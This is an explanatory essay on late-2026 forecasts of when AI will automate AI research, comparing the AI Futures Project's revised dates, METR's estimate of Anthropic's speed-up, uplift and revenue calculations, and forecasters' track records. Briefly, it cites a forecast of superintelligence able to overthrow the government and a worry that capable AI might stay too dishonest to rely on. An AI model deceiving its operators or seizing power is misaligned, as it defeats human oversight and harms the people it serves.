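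The rental price of AI chips is another useful sign. Todd reasons that if AI could do the work of skilled employees, companies would bid up the price of the chips it runs on. In spring 2026, an H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent, and he estimated that it could run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5. If each were worth even $5 an hour to a business, the chip would do $50 worth of work an hour. Rental prices had typically fallen by about 30 percent a year, but they rose by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote. If they fell unusually quickly while models improved, that would suggest either that the extra AI labour wasn't worth much or that companies had built too many data centres. The first explanation would count directly against a takeoff. The second would make chips cheaper for researchers at first, but could discourage investors from paying for more chips.

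## When do forecasters now expect automated AI research, and why do they disagree?

Several well-known forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows it down. A panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected a broader milestone around 2050. Different definitions explain some of this gap, but most comes from disagreements about the evidence and how to extend current trends.

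### The November revision

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their August forecasts much earlier. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

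Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8, because they treat the speed-up as a multiplication; adding 80 percent of the extra speed would give 1.8). By the same calculation, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up becomes 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone.

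Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

When new evidence conflicts this sharply with a model, either could be wrong. Suppose METR would report a doubling 90 percent of the time if AI's true contribution were at least 1.7, and 15 percent of the time if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the August model should then raise their probability that the contribution is at least 1.7 from 4 percent to only 20 percent. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that the model was wrong, which is reasonable because it has needed large corrections before. But they couldn't establish what was wrong with it, and they still used it to produce one of their new dates.

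### Six ways to get a date

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research judgement keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index adds more and more uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion | some time in 2027 |
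| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. When the group also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the runs that pass both tests. Either way, the result depends on runs that were very unusual in the August model.

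The research-judgement method is more informative because it gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes that progress won't accelerate beyond its recent pace. The forecast therefore depends on the recent pace being as fast as METR thinks, but not on an intelligence explosion having begun.

The index method gives two dates because nobody knows how much AI was helping a year ago. If the staff's reports are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI was barely helping a year ago, its contribution must have grown faster to reach today's level, and the date is earlier, in July 2027.

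Anthropic's automation data are risky to extrapolate, because the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. Claude's share of the work rose quickly between February and August but could still level off at 90 percent. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

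Six methods mostly point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so a mistake about Anthropic would shift several of the dates at once. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

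### The uplift calculation

The group's simplest method dates from August and predicts an earlier milestone, the automated coder. Lifland and colleagues assume that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI could replace all the human coders, and D is the doubling time in months, then:

months to go = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. The excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

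| Change | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Full automation needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
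| Full automation needs an uplift of 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The required uplift is the hardest input to estimate, but it affects the date least. Raising it from 20 to 100 delays the date by only a year. The doubling time matters much more, because the whole wait is proportional to it. Changing two inputs together widens the range further. The date is May 2027 if uplift starts at 4 and its excess over 1 doubles every 3.5 months, and January 2031 if uplift starts at 1.2 and the excess doubles every 8 months.

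The values of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's study of programmers, which probably understated the benefits of AI. The value of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey in the spring. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise, partly because Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

The doubling time has weaker support. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, though, because the first figure was a median among people chosen for using Claude Code heavily and the second was a geometric mean. The group lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought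 growth was slower.

Small errors in the first survey also matter a lot. If employees overstated their uplift by a fifth both times, the true figures would be about 1.04 and 3.3. The excess over 1 would then have risen 56-fold, doubling in just over a month. Growth would therefore look too slow if the exaggeration were constant, and too fast if it grew over time.

Cotra's estimate that labour uplift at Anthropic was about 10 by November shows why METR's report changed these forecasts so much. If coding uplift were also 10 and its excess still doubled every five months, an automated coder would arrive in April 2027. This comparison is rough because her figure covers all research work, not just coding.

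### Can revenue predict automation?

The AI Futures Project also tried using revenue to predict when the automated coder would arrive. It fitted an exponential curve to the leading AI company's yearly revenue at each level of the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is roughly a year's progress. The group expected growth to slow, so it assumed revenue would grow between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

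Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If that grew sixfold a year, it would reach $500 billion in about 14 months and $1 trillion in about 18. Doubling the guess about the revenue needed therefore adds less than five months.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is a less direct sign of coding ability. A company can earn more by raising prices or by moving chips from research to serving customers. The trend also can't last long, because two years of sixfold annual growth would turn $65 billion into $2.3 trillion, more than twice the sales of any company today.

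Kokotajlo's estimates from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for an automated coder. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, and took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because he guessed the inputs for all three estimates. The group acknowledges that its authors might have subconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs for it.

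### Who expects what, and when?

Other forecasters have given dates for a wide range of milestones. Clark based his May forecast on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, a test of fine-tuning small models, the best AI systems scored between 25 and 28 percent in April, compared with 51 percent for human researchers. Clark didn't expect full automation in 2026, but thought AI might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably starting with a model well behind the frontier.

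Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that he expects AGI as early as 2028, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). He suggests a demanding test, described in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, in which researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out Einstein's general theory of relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for something much easier, AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

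OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI.

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimate as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The AI researcher Ege Erdil compared dates with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The latest dates in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

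| Forecaster | Date given, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | April–May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes this century |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May | Same | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
| Clark | May | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | Over 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
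| OpenAI | September | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
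| Sentinel | Reported 19 November | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Legg | 25 November | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50 percent before 2028, provisionally 65 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Same | About 20 percent before 2029 |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

The earlier dates differ partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. An AI could build its own successor, as Clark describes, without outperforming the best human researchers. It could also be an excellent researcher and still be unable to manage a hotel or derive relativity from the physics of 1911.

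Differences between the milestones can't explain most of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels. The AI Futures Project's broader milestone is harder in that it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, while the panels' milestone requires it to beat 90th-percentile professionals. The panels' milestone does cover every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single one where AI lags could delay it for years. But AI that meets the AI Futures Project's milestone should come close to meeting the panels' too. The two groups' forecasts for very similar achievements therefore differ by about two decades.

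The panels also answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs and company data. We don't know what they would say now. Their medians leave out the possibility that the milestone won't arrive this century, and including it would make the medians later.

Medians can also make people seem further apart than they are. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but Erdil still gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029. Patel reports that the two agreed their probabilities were not enormously different, and that either was high enough to require serious planning.

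### Same evidence, different conclusions

Forecasters disagree partly about which evidence to trust. Naam relies most on how often agents finish real tasks at OpenAI and Google, and calculates that their time horizons there are dozens of times shorter than benchmarks imply. Redwood Research had estimated in the spring that the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work inside AI companies was only a factor of two or three. Progress on METR's tasks is a good guide to what AI will soon do inside the companies if Redwood's figure is right, but forecasts based on it could be off by years if Naam's is.

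People who accept the same evidence can still choose different models. The three forecasters who wrote the August update used the same basic model and had discussed the evidence together, but their dates for an automated coder were far apart.

| Author | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
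| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. He worried, among other things, that AI might become skilled enough to do all the coding but remain too dishonest or careless for a company to rely on. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, choosing 2030 when his model predicted December 2028, and in August he was glad he had. Three months later he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, so his current forecast implies that the 2025 adjustment was a mistake.

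Forecasters disagree most about whether the recent speed-up in AI progress will compound. Cotra points out that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If progress instead stays twice as fast as before, a milestone that was ten years away at the old rate is still five years away. Both scenarios fit a year of data reasonably well. Patel thinks AI as good as the best human researchers may be a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

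Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between these. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks other forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but should have made much of this change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

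### Whose forecasts have been accurate?

Over the past 18 months, almost everyone underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public did worst and experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but his forecasts were still mostly too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median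 forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, which was about 28 years later than it happened.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the optimists a worse record, counting only one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. These results are compatible with Todd's, because five famous predictions are a tiny sample and the ledger counts a prediction as missed even if it comes true a few months late.

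Todd's rule gives a rough way to adjust OpenAI's target of March 2028, which was 18 months away in September. If OpenAI takes one to three times as long as it plans, it will have an automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be an earlier test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define that prediction precisely enough to check, and judged it unlikely to come true.

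These track records are a good reason to discount late dates from forecasters who badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. But nobody has a track record of predicting the automation of research, since it has never happened. Most forecasters, including superforecasters, were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may still be right about how long AI will take to replace every kind of professional.

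### Incentives and one redacted report

AI companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that a breakthrough is close. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and a near date makes that more urgent. Forecasters may also be reluctant to abandon a view they are known for, whether it is the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, set in 2027, or a sceptic's long-held view that AI is overhyped. These motives don't show who is right, but they make a forecast more useful when its author publishes the inputs, as the AI Futures Project did in August, so that others can change them.

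The November forecasts also share much of their evidence, so their agreement shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. Cotra, Patel, and Lifland and colleagues all rely partly on METR's report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3, all three forecasts probably changed too much.

These forecasters also talk to one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments on her post. Patel researched and wrote much of his essay with others, including Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. These discussions can catch mistakes, but they can also make a small group's opinions look like a broad consensus.

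The AI Futures Project, Clark and Greenblatt all made forecasts before METR's report. In August, the AI Futures Project's medians for an automated coder ranged from late 2027 to the start of 2030. Clark gave a better than 60 percent chance of automated research by the end of 2028, while Greenblatt put it at just under 30 percent. Someone who ignored METR's report could therefore still think automation before 2030 quite likely, but would have much less reason to expect it in 2027.

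### What if someone slows it down?

Many of the earliest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues state this condition, and so does Christiano. Until August, the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. It then decided to forecast AI progress at the fastest technically feasible pace, so its dates are earlier than the ones it would give for when these systems will actually arrive.

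Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The overall chance is then 42 percent. If a long slowdown happens, nobody will be able to check whether the 60 percent was reasonable.

Companies have begun to talk about slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn reports. OpenAI also acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. That same month, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

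So far their actions have been much smaller. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in July would barely affect a forecast, but a lasting slowdown would have a larger effect. In the August calculation, increasing the doubling time from five months to ten would delay the automated coder from May 2028 to early 2030. Each company also has a strong reason to keep going if its competitors do.

The US government has shown that it can intervene quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But rules about releasing models to customers wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using them for its own research, the use that matters most for these forecasts.

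Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin around June 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over AI research.
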